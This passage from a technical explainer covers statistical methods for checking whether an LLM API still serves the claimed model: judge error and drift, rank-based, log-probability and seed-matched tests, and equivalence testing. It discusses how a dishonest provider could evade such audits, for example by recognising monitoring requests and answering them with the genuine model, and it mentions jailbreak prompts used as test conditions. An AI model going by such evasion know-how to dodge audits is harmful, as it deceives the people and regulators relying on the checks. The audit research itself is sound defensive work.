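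The judge will make mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of true yes answers that it labels yes, and its *specificity* is the share of true no answers that it labels no. If a model's true rate of yes is p, the rate among the labels is

r = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p.

The first term in the last expression is the same for both models and cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

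observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the observed difference is 0.85 times the true one. True rates of 84% and 60% become observed rates of 76.4% and 56.0%, so a gap of 24 percentage points shrinks to 20.4. A fall of 8 points, from 84% to 76%, appears as 6.8. Detecting it takes about 70% more answers, because the gap is smaller and the labels vary more than the true verdicts do. Dividing the observed difference by 0.85 recovers the true one on average, but it also magnifies the sampling error, and the factor of 0.85 is itself an estimate.

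The examiner can't calculate the factor from accuracy alone, because accuracy also depends on how common each label is. Liao and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to rate answers as negative or positive, and it agreed with human labels 91.5% of the time in a check based on 100 answers. But a judge that labelled every answer yes would be right 84% of the time on the reference model's answers. Its sensitivity would be 1, its specificity 0 and the factor 0, so it could never detect a difference. The examiner therefore needs enough human-labelled examples of both verdicts.

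### Blind labels and reactions to style

An inaccurate judge does not inflate the false-alarm rate if it isn't told which model wrote each answer. Each label then depends only on the answer's text and any randomness in the judge. If the two models have the same output distribution, the answers and their labels are exchangeable, so the judge is equally likely to mislabel an answer from either model.

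This protection fails if the judge receives the models' names or different instructions for the two sets. The examiner should mix the two sets together and have the judge label each answer in a separate request. Separate requests also avoid position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a side-by-side comparison.

The guarantee from blind labelling holds only under the null hypothesis that the texts have the same distribution. If the candidate gives the same advice in a different style, that hypothesis is false and the guarantee no longer applies. The attenuation formula also assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models.

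Suppose both models recommend honesty 84% of the time, but the candidate adds many caveats to its advice, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80 on these answers. The observed rates are then 76.4% for the reference and 68.0% for the candidate. The larger the sample, the more certain the test is to reject the null hypothesis. An examiner who assumes the labels are correct will then report an 8.4-point shift in values that did not happen.

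Judges react to features that should be irrelevant. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges from two model families on four datasets. Stronger judges had less position bias and less verbosity bias (a reaction to an answer's length), but still had some of both. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) attached descriptions of defects to research proposals that had none, taking each description from an unrelated proposal. Scores fell with every judge for which the paper reports this comparison.

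To check whether style affects the automated judge's labels, the examiner can have people label a random sample of answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote each one, and estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model. If the estimates differ, the same correction can't be used for both models. The human labels then give a better estimate of the difference between the models, though a less precise one because there are fewer of them. Narrow questions should also help, since style is less likely to affect the judge's response to "Does the answer recommend telling her?" than to "How honest is this answer?"

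### When the judge itself changes

A judge model can change between versions. If the examiner scored the reference answers in January and the candidate's in June, a difference might come from the judge alone. For example, if the judge's sensitivity rose from 0.90 to 0.97 and its specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.90, a model that recommends honesty 84% of the time in both months would appear to go from 76.4% to 83.1%.

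In 2026, Zhang and Yang measured such changes by having old and new versions of a judge score the same research proposals. They expressed the changes in standard deviations of the scores.

| Judge versions | Change on the same proposals |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter by 0.11, not clearly different from zero |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score |
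| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Stricter by 0.73 |

Newer judges were thus not consistently stricter or more lenient. Gemma's average shift was small because large shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. Subtracting the average shift can't correct for shifts in both directions. For Qwen and Gemma, even a straight-line correction fitted to the full set of proposals removed less than 8% of the variation in individual score shifts.

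A same-model comparison wouldn't catch a collapse like Mistral's, because a judge that gives almost every answer the same score rarely produces a false alarm. Reading a few of the judge's written explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since they were still specific to each proposal. The same version could still distinguish good from bad when it reviewed code. An examiner should therefore test the judge on the kind of answers it will score, including human-labelled examples of each verdict.

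Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version of the judge with about 200 calls before it replaces the old one. They advise against using the new version if its scores have collapsed onto one value, and they advise rescoring if the order of the texts has changed. If only the average has moved, a correction is enough. They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data. Under the rule, the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 then called for a correction, and scores on a larger set of proposals confirmed the diagnosis.

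Rescoring is usually practical for every comparison of two models. The examiner mixes the stored answers from both models and has one fixed version of the judge label them all with the same instructions and settings. With fifty answers from each model, this takes 100 calls. The labels then depend only on the texts again, so the permutation test is valid. A judge with downloadable weights is preferable because the examiner can keep the exact file. The judge may still react to style after rescoring, so the human check remains necessary.

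If the judge runs behind an API, it may change without notice, even partway through the scoring. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) monitors for this with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled texts that the judge keeps rescoring. The texts and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs.

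An anchor set can reveal that old and new scores aren't comparable, but the examiner still needs the stored text of the old answers to have the new judge label them.

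## Using token probabilities when they are available

The tests so far use only text, so they must estimate a model's probabilities by counting answers. If the rate of yes in the patient example falls from 84% to 76%, a test with fifty answers from each model detects the fall only about 10% of the time. Suppose the API also returns the natural log of the probability of "yes" with each reply, which would fall from −0.174 to −0.274. If serving noise typically moves this value by 0.02 between requests, three requests to each model would be enough to detect the change.

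An examiner can get token probabilities from the candidate's API, if it returns them, or from a local copy of the reference model, which can also score the candidate's text.

| Method | Needed from the candidate | Needed from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel test | Text | Text |
| Tied prompts | First token, at low temperature | First tokens collected earlier |
| Rank-based test | One answer per prompt | Full local model |
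| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the top tokens | The same, recorded earlier |
| Seed-matched check | Text, random seed and sampling method | Full local model |

Returned probabilities are the hardest of these to get. Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached on OpenRouter supplied any. Reasoning models don't support log-probabilities, according to an error message a user quotes in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Providers have reason to be cautious because researchers have used log-probabilities to infer proprietary details such as the width of a model's internal layers. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin asks providers to return them at least for open-weight and non-frontier models, where model stealing is not a threat.

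### The rank-based test, step by step

The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* needs only text from the candidate:

1. Send the candidate 100 different prompts and collect one answer to each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the local reference model, using the same sampling settings.
3. Score every answer with the reference model.
4. For each prompt, find where the candidate's score falls among the 100 reference scores.
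5. Test whether these positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The score is the average log-rank. At each point in an answer, the reference model's probabilities are used to rank every token in the vocabulary from most to least likely. If the three tokens of "Tell her today" have ranks 1, 1 and 12, the score is (0 + 0 + 2.48)/3 = 0.83. A high score means that the answer contains tokens the reference model would rarely produce. Zhu and colleagues chose log-rank over four other scores, including the log-likelihood, because it best separated original from altered models. They compared the scores on the same models and some of the same alterations that they later used to measure power, so the measured power may be slightly too high.

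If a of the m reference scores are lower than the candidate's and b are tied with it, the candidate's position is

r = (a + U × b)/m,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. With 63 lower scores, 4 ties and a draw of U = 0.5, r is (63 + 2)/100 = 0.65.

If the two models have the same distribution, the candidate's answer comes from the same distribution as the 100 reference answers, so it is equally likely to land in any of the 101 places when all the answers are sorted by score. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) applies the same idea to replies within a conversation and calls this arrangement a lineup. It takes its reference replies from the claimed model's official API and can score them from the text alone, so a version of the test is possible without access to the model's weights.

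The random draw spreads tied answers evenly over the places they share, so r is close to uniform for every prompt, whether its answers are predictable or varied. The examiner can therefore pool positions from 100 unrelated prompts. r isn't exactly uniform, because the formula leaves the candidate's own answer out of the count. *API-TAIL* includes it by using (a + U(b + 1))/(m + 1), which gives 0.649 in the example. The correction is negligible with 100 reference answers, but with only four and no ties, the original formula would give exactly 0 or 1 two times in five.

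The Cramér–von Mises test then compares the n sorted positions with evenly spaced ones:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]².

Suppose five prompts give positions of 0.35, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The evenly spaced values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so ω² is 0.017 + 0.3175 = 0.334. The p-value is about 0.11, which is too high to reject equality. If 100 prompts gave each of these positions 20 times, ω² would be about 6.7, far above the 5% threshold of roughly 0.46.

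Pooling across prompts can also hide differences that cancel out. Suppose the reference model answers yes, its more likely token, 84% of the time on every prompt, while the candidate answers yes 76% of the time on half the prompts and 92% on the rest. Yes answers get positions between 0 and 0.84, and no answers get positions between 0.84 and 1. The candidate still answers yes 84% of the time overall, so the pooled positions are uniform and the test has no power to detect this change. The kernel statistic squares the difference on each prompt before adding, so it would detect the change with enough answers.

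### Power against altered models

A dishonest provider might use a cheaper model for only some requests. Zhu and colleagues simulated this by replacing a share of the candidate's answers, from none to all, with answers from an altered model. They scored each test by its average power across these shares. A test that can't detect the replacements would score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate. A test that detected every provider replacing more than a tenth of its answers, and no others, would score about 0.9.

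Each of the three tests used 100 requests to the candidate. The rank-based and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests used 100 prompts once each, and the kernel test used ten prompts ten times each. The prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and answers had at most 30 tokens.

| Altered model | Rank-based test | Kernel test | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
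| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

Every method failed on the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, and the results for 8-bit Llama were little better. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test used the same log-rank scores as the rank-based test but pooled the raw values, which differ greatly between prompts. This variation probably hid the smaller differences between models.

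The type of prompt mattered too. For 4-bit Gemma, the rank-based test's average power fell from 0.392 on chat to 0.297 on mathematics and 0.136 on programming, where the kernel test did better (0.170). Leaving out 8-bit Mistral and Gemma, which again escaped every test, the rank-based test had the highest figure in six of the eight mathematics and programming comparisons. (The paper's text gives seven, but its results show six.)

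Hidden system prompts were much easier to detect. In requests to Mistral and Gemma, the researchers included one of three jailbreak prompts, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The rank-based test averaged between 0.858 and 0.895, and the kernel test between 0.753 and 0.816.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama and Mistral on 500 examples from either Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, or BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions and answers. The rank-based test had more power than the others throughout, and with both datasets it detected changes within the first pass through the data, which is about 16 weight updates.

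Sending each natural prompt only once makes the audit hard for a provider to recognise. The experiments didn't include a provider that knows the method. Such a provider might use the genuine model to answer prompts that are likely to expose the substitute.

### Allowing for honest settings

The rank-based test assumes that the examiner knows the provider's sampling settings. *API-TAIL*, whose calibration for many honest settings left the rank-based test powerless against small substitutions, uses the local model's probabilities differently. It measures how surprising each answer is, compared with what the reference model would produce on average:

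z = Σₜ(sₜ − Hₜ)/√(Σₜσₜ²).

Here sₜ is minus the log-probability of token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are its mean and variance under the reference model. The method finds the temperature at which the z values of all the answers sum to nearly zero, which absorbs shifts that affect every answer. It then counts the answers with z above 3. The alarm threshold is high enough that none of 16 to 19 honest configurations triggers it more than 5% of the time.

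When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method had a median power of 0.99 across 16 tests. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints serving the claimed model. But the method almost always failed to detect one deployment of an earlier release of the same Qwen model when it gave long answers, even when it supplied a quarter of them.

These scores depend on very unlikely tokens. Using only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, the number many APIs return, reduced power on long Qwen answers from 0.69 to 0.08. A full local model is therefore much more useful here than a short list of probabilities.

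Counting surprising answers can also miss a reversal of values. In the patient example, a one-word "no" has a z value of 2.29 at a temperature of 1, because the reference model answers "no" 16% of the time. A candidate that always answered "no" would never produce a z value above 3, and fitting the temperature would lower its z values further.

### Log-probability tracking

Log-probability tracking needs no local model. The examiner sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output and records the log-probabilities that come with it. After repeating this N times in each of two periods, the examiner averages the log-probability of each token in each period and computes

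S = (1/K) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|,

where K is the number of different tokens seen and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the two averages for token i. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the method gives it the lowest log-probability in that list, since its true value can't be higher.

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.40, −1.60 and −2.30 in the first period and −0.45, −1.50 and −2.36 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.06, so their mean, S, is 0.07. A permutation test shuffles whole replies between the two periods to check whether serving noise could produce a value that large. In this example, the most likely token's probability falls from 67.0% to 63.8%. Detecting that fall by counting sampled tokens would take more than 3,000 replies from each period for 80% power.

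The choice of prompt made little difference. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over the prompt "x". They explain that updates such as fine-tuning usually change all of a model's weights, so they affect the output even for an unrelated prompt.

### Small changes on TinyChange

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered copies of a model, with changes of increasing size. Some copies are fine-tuned on between 1 and 512 conversations, one at a time. Others have a share of their weights set to zero, starting from about one in a thousand, or have random noise added to every weight. The training conversations came from GPT-4 because its style resembles that of the tested models, which makes the changes hard to detect.

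They applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared log-probability tracking, the kernel test, and a method that compares accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. Each test used ten samples per prompt from each model.

| Method | ROC AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
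| Kernel test | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the clearest advantage over the algebra questions is lower cost. The figures are based on GPT-4.1 prices and one sample per prompt each hour, so ten samples take ten hours to collect. In a later run on nine models, Chauvin and colleagues found that log-probability tracking still performed best and tied prompts performed almost as well.

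The differences in sensitivity were larger. Chauvin and colleagues counted detection as reliable at an AUC of 0.9. Log-probability tracking reached that level when one weight in 1,024 had been removed, whereas the algebra questions required removing about one in 16 and the kernel test one in two.

LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added parameters, was hard to detect with every method. On the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. The result that the method can detect a single step therefore applies to ordinary fine-tuning, and LoRA may need many more steps before the method can detect the change.

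### Suspected changes on commercial services

In 2025, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers. For each one, they computed S between adjacent sets of 24 hourly replies. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this rule was much less sensitive than the laboratory test.

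It still produced 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The total counts two changes twice because each appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for a model. Fireworks AI had 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none in a combined 6.9 years of tracking. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. The researchers had no confirmed list of real changes, so they couldn't calculate how many alarms were false or how many changes they missed.

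Providers can also block the method. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A provider could recognise the monitoring requests and keep answering them with the old model. Some changes don't affect the first token, such as making the end marker more likely later in the text to shorten answers at busy times.

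### Matching the random seed

*DiFR* removes the randomness of sampling by using the same random numbers in both models. Most modern serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. A random seed determines those numbers, so an examiner who has the weights, the seed and the sampling code can compute which token the model should have chosen. When the provider's token differs, *DiFR* measures how far that token's total falls below the expected token's. More than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly.

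This tests whether the provider ran the specified computation, not whether two distributions are equal. *DiFR* counts a wrong seed as a fault even though the output distribution is unchanged. Two identical models that each answer yes to the patient question 84% of the time will disagree on 27% of answers if their seeds differ. With matching seeds and no serving noise, identical models never disagree, while models with rates of 84% and 76% disagree on 8% of answers, so fifty answers would include at least one mismatch 98% of the time. Seeds can't be matched when the provider won't accept a seed or the weights are secret. At temperature zero no seed is needed, but a dishonest provider could run the genuine model only for those requests.

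### An alarm without a direction

Log-probability tracking can detect a change after a single fine-tuning step, but it can't show whether that step made the model more honest with patients, less honest or neither. The statistic S adds up absolute differences, so it doesn't record their direction, and the probabilities of the tokens that follow "x" don't measure honesty. The rank-based test has the same limitation, since it flagged training on ordinary instructions as well as training on harmful answers.

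S measures how far the probabilities moved on one prompt, so a larger S doesn't mean a more important change either. An update can move those probabilities a long way without affecting the model's advice. A light LoRA update trained on medical dilemmas could change the advice while barely affecting the reply to "x", so finding no change with the monitor is weak evidence that the model's values are unchanged.

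Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify what kind of change occurred. They argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, and they suggest using the method as a cheap first check, followed by a fuller investigation if it detects a change.

Token probabilities can help in that investigation if the prompt itself asks about values. When the patient question requires a one-word answer, a fall in the log-probability of "yes" from −0.174 to −0.274 shows both the direction and the size of the shift. The examiner has to add up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes", and check that the verdict comes in the first token. If the model reasons before it answers, the verdict depends on the sampled reasoning, so the examiner has to collect many answers instead.

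## Showing that two models are close enough

A regulator who certified a model last year may want evidence that the current version still refuses borderline medical questions at about the same rate. The tests described so far can't provide that evidence, because they can only show that two models differ.

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, give two reasons why tests for a difference don't suit this purpose. The first is that a test may miss a real difference because it lacks power. Suppose the reference model refuses 12 of 200 questions and the candidate refuses 13 of 200. The p-value is about 0.84, yet the candidate's true refusal rate could easily be four percentage points higher than the reference model's or three points lower. If "no difference found" counted as a pass, an examiner who collected fewer answers would be more likely to pass a changed model.

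The second is that, with a large enough sample, a test will reject equality for almost any real pair of models. If the true refusal rates are 6.0% and 6.1%, a test with a million answers from each model will detect a difference about 84% of the time. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, makes the same point about a study with more than 11,000 paired trials, where an effect far too small to matter would still be statistically significant. The problem disappears only when the two distributions are exactly equal, and running two copies of one model on different chips or software is enough to make their distributions slightly different.

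### Three null hypotheses

To show that two models are close enough, the examiner has to set a margin, θ, for how small the distance D between them must be. D could be the gap between their refusal rates or the distance between their whole output distributions.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Difference test | D = 0 | The models differ by some unknown amount |
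| Tolerance test | D ≤ θ | The models differ by more than θ |
| Equivalence test | D ≥ θ | The models differ by less than θ |

Liu and Gandy call tolerance tests "robust tests" because they ignore deviations too small to matter. This keeps large samples from causing rejections over trivial differences, but a tolerance test with too few answers can still miss a difference that matters. Passing one therefore doesn't show that a model is close to the reference. Only the equivalence test starts by assuming that the models differ and requires evidence from the data to reject that assumption.

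With a threshold of 0.05, a tolerance test wrongly accuses an acceptable model at most 5% of the time, and an equivalence test wrongly passes an unacceptable one at most 5% of the time. A provider accused of swapping models would want the first guarantee and a regulator would want the second. An examiner can run both tests on the same answers, and if neither rejects, the data are too few to settle the matter. (The audit by Richter and colleagues uses a tolerance test that the examiner can keep running as answers arrive.)

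### Two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test for a single number is the *two one-sided tests* procedure, or TOST. Let d be the candidate's refusal rate minus the reference's. The null hypothesis that the gap is at least θ covers two possibilities, d ≥ θ and d ≤ −θ, and TOST tests each one separately:

z₁ = (d̂ − θ)/SE and z₂ = (d̂ + θ)/SE, with SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

Here d̂ is the observed gap, p₁ and p₂ are the observed rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. The examiner declares equivalence if z₁ is below −1.645 and z₂ is above 1.645. The p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two one-sided p-values.

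Suppose the reference refuses 120 of 2,000 questions and the candidate refuses 132 of 2,000. The observed gap is 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.77 points. With a margin of ±2 points, z₁ is −1.82 and z₂ is 3.38, so the models pass with a p-value of 0.034. With a margin of ±1 point, z₁ is −0.52 and the p-value is 0.30, so they fail.

The 90% confidence interval, d̂ ± 1.645 × SE, leads to the same conclusions. Here it runs from −0.7 to +1.9 points. Both one-sided tests reject exactly when this interval lies inside the margins. A 90% interval gives a test with a 5% error rate because it leaves a 5% chance of error on each side, and the true gap can't be both above the upper margin and below the lower one. A 95% interval corresponds to a stricter test with a 2.5% error rate. It would run from −0.9 to +2.1 points, which extends past the upper margin of +2.

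The table applies all three tests to five pairs of refusal counts, with a margin of 2 points for the tolerance and equivalence tests.

| Refusals | 90% interval, in points | Shows a difference? | Shows a gap above 2? | Shows a gap below 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13 of 200 | −3.5 to +4.5 | No | No | No |
| 120 and 132 of 2,000 | −0.7 to +1.9 | No | No | Yes |
| 120 and 180 of 2,000 | +1.6 to +4.4 | Yes | No | No |
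| 120 and 240 of 2,000 | +4.5 to +7.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60,000 and 61,000 of 1,000,000 | +0.04 to +0.16 | Yes | No | Yes |

The models in the last row are both significantly different and equivalent because the gap between them is real but far smaller than the margin. With 200 answers from each model, the interval is eight points wide, so it could not fit between −2 and +2 even if the two counts were identical.

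The formula for the standard error is unreliable for rare behaviours. If neither model gives a harmful answer in 200 attempts, the standard error is zero and the models pass at any margin. But a model with a true harmful-answer rate of 1.5% would produce none in 200 attempts about 5% of the time. The examiner needs an exact method for such counts. The formula also assumes independent answers. When several answers share a prompt and the conclusion should extend to other prompts, the examiner can estimate the standard error by resampling whole prompts, much as Ferrara resampled whole test items.

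### Five model updates that failed

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied an equivalence test to real model updates. Language models graded 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and Sunkavalli measured their agreement with human graders using quadratically weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Before collecting data, Sunkavalli registered the prediction that updates would make the models harsher or more lenient but leave their agreement with humans within ±0.02 of its previous value. None of the five updates passed the equivalence test.

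| Update | Change in agreement, 90% interval | Change in average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +0.025 to +0.059 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −0.128 to −0.090 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −0.021 to −0.001 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +0.122 to +0.172 | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −0.013 to +0.030 | −71 |

The five failures mean different things. For both Sonnet updates and the Nova update, the whole interval lies beyond the margin, so agreement changed by more than 0.02. The Opus interval excludes zero but extends only 0.001 beyond the margin, so any change was probably small. The Llama interval contains both zero and values beyond the margin, so that failure shows only that the data were insufficient.

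Passing an equivalence test on one score does not show that two models are equivalent on another. Even if the two Llama versions had passed, they would not have been interchangeable, because the newer one graded essays 71 points lower on average.

### Equivalence of whole distributions

Liu and Gandy extend equivalence testing from single scores to whole distributions, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kernel-based distance introduced earlier, as D. Their null hypothesis is MMD(P, Q) ≥ θ, using the unsquared MMD. They propose two tests.

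The first uses a normal approximation. With N answers in total, it computes

S = √N × (estimated MMD² − θ²)/σ̂,

where σ̂ is an estimate, from the same answers, of how much the estimated MMD² varies between samples. The test declares equivalence if S is below −1.645. When the models differ, the estimate is roughly normally distributed around the true MMD² in large samples, so the error rate approaches 5% at the margin.

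This normal approximation gets worse as θ approaches zero. When the two distributions are equal, the estimate of θ isn't normally distributed even in large samples, and when they are nearly equal, the normal curve still fits poorly. The estimate σ̂ can also be too small.

The problem is easy to see with yes-or-no answers. With the exact-match kernel, MMD is √2 times the gap between the two models' rates, and σ̂ is roughly proportional to the observed gap. If the observed gap is close to zero by chance, so is σ̂, which makes S very negative, and the models pass. Suppose the true refusal rates are 6% and 7%, the examiner has 2,000 answers from each model, and the margin corresponds to a gap of exactly one percentage point. The normal test would wrongly declare equivalence about 16% of the time. TOST would never do so here, because its interval is too wide to fit inside ±1 point.

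The second test avoids the normal approximation by using the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Write P̂ and Q̂ for the two sets of answers that the examiner collected. Then

MMD(P, Q) ≤ MMD(P, P̂) + MMD(P̂, Q̂) + MMD(Q̂, Q).

The middle term is the distance the examiner observes, and the other two are sampling errors. If the models really are at least θ apart, the observed distance can fall short of θ by no more than the sum of the two sampling errors. The examiner estimates how large that sum could be with a bootstrap, which means resampling the data:

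1. Compute the MMD between the two sets of answers.
2. From each set, draw a new set of the same size with replacement, and compute the MMD between the new set and the one it came from.
3. Add the two distances from step 2. Repeat many times and find the value η that 95% of the sums stay below.
4. Declare equivalence if the observed MMD plus η is less than θ.

The bootstrap test is conservative, which reduces its power. It allows for the worst case, in which both sampling errors make the difference look as small as possible. With 120 and 132 refusals out of 2,000, TOST could show equivalence within 1.9 points, but the bootstrap test with the exact-match kernel could show it only within about 2.3, so it would not show equivalence at a margin of ±2.

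Liu and Gandy's estimate of MMD² includes each answer's similarity to itself, which inflates the distance. This is harmless in a permutation test with samples of equal size, but an equivalence test compares the distance with a fixed margin, so the models are less likely to pass.

In simulations with samples from two normal distributions, the normal test had more power but passed too many pairs whose distance was at or near the margin, especially when the margin was small. The bootstrap test controlled its error rate. Liu and Gandy ran most of these simulations with related tests that require a formula for the reference distribution, then found the same pattern with MMD.

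They also compared images of the handwritten digit 1 with mixtures of 1s and 3s. The normal test again made too many errors, while the bootstrap test was well calibrated and passed nearly every pair of samples when the mixture contained no 3s. Each setting had only 100 repetitions, so an observed error rate could easily be four percentage points away from the true one. This is enough precision to show that the normal test fails, but not to confirm that the bootstrap test's error rate is exactly right.

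### What a kernel equivalence test on text would need

Liu and Gandy's experiments used only numbers and images, so their paper gives no direct evidence of how the tests perform on language models.

The choice of kernel matters even more in an equivalence test than in a difference test. With the Hamming kernel, a difference test can't detect the earlier change from "yes yes" and "no no" to "yes no" and "no yes". With the same kernel and enough answers, an equivalence test would wrongly certify that the two models are close, which is worse than missing the change.

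A universal kernel avoids this but can make the certificate uninformative. Suppose the examiner has 250 long answers from each model, all different, and uses the exact-match kernel. The observed MMD is 0.089 and η is about 0.133, so the bootstrap test can't certify any margin below about 0.22. But two models that each choose uniformly from their own million answers, with no answer in common, have a true MMD of only 0.0014. Any margin the test could certify would therefore also count these two models as close enough, even though they never give the same answer.

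The margin also has to be tied to a concrete difference in outputs, because how much an MMD of 0.1 matters depends on the kernel. In the earlier calculation with embeddings, a fall in yes verdicts from 84% to 60% produced an MMD of about 0.10. With a margin of 0.15, two models that differed that much would count as close enough.

The examiner can choose a meaningful margin by copying the design of the digit experiment. The examiner replaces a share ε of the reference model's answers with unacceptable ones, such as answers that give the opposite advice. The distance between the original distribution and this mixture is ε times the distance between the original and the unacceptable answers. If the examiner would tolerate 2% of unacceptable answers, the margin is 0.02 times the distance between the original and the unacceptable answers. A harmless change of style could still exceed this margin,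 so a failure would need further investigation.

When there are several prompts, the bootstrap should resample answers within each prompt, for the same reason that a permutation test shuffles labels within each prompt.

For most questions about values, it will be simpler to give each answer a behaviour score and use TOST. The margin is then in percentage points, so people can discuss it without understanding kernels.

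### Setting the margin

The best basis for a margin is the harm a difference would do. If a service receives 100,000 dangerous requests a day, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 2,000 more harmful answers, and the rate of harmful answers could rise from 1% to nearly 3%. For rare behaviours, the margin therefore has to be small compared with the rate.

The two margins needn't be equal. An examiner who considers a fall in refusals dangerous and a rise annoying might allow a fall of 0.5 points and a rise of 3. The models with 120 and 132 refusals would fail this test, even though the candidate refused more often, because the 90% interval extends down to −0.7 points.

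The examiner can also base the margin on how much an unchanged model naturally varies. If its refusal rate moves by half a percentage point between hardware set-ups that users already accept, a test with a much smaller margin would find that the model isn't close enough to itself. The examiner has to measure this variation with samples large enough to distinguish it from sampling error.

In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to answer a housing survey as if they were American residents, and compared the answers with those of 843 real people. The total variation distance between the people and the model Qwen 2.5 14B averaged 0.561, while the distance between two random samples of the human answers was 0.098. Sampling error therefore can't explain the difference between the model and the people. But because the 0.098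 would shrink with larger samples, it is no guide to how much difference is acceptable, though it is easy to misuse as one.

A third basis for the margin is the precision the measurement needs. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether models solve puzzles equally well in English and Korean. They set a margin of ±10 points in advance because their benchmark defines each difficulty level as a range of accuracy within 10 points of a target. For the 12 models that could solve a reasonable number of puzzles, the gap between languages ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points, and all 12 passed the test.

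On three types of puzzle with exactly matched items, an ordinary difference test found gaps between languages in four of the models, all of at most 4.8 points. As in the last row of the refusal table, these gaps were nominally significant but within the margin. The study compared languages within one model, but the same reasoning applies to comparing two models.

Whether ±10 points is a sensible margin depends on the model. Solar-100B solved about 15% of the English puzzles, so a score of 5% in Korean would have been within the margin despite being only a third as high.

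### Reporting the smallest margin

An examiner with no good reason to prefer a particular margin can report the smallest one at which the models would pass. For a symmetric margin, this is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. It is 1.9 points for the models with 120 and 132 refusals, and 4.5 points for 12 and 13 refusals out of 200, because the smaller sample gives a wider interval. Readers can then compare the reported margin with the largest difference they would accept.

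Ferrara took this approach after altering the internal computation of eight open-weight models and asking them whether anything had changed. The score over 11,216 paired trials was 0.5007, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the smallest margin the data supported was 0.0015. A model trained to detect such alterations scored close to 1 in the same set-up, so the measurement could detect the ability.

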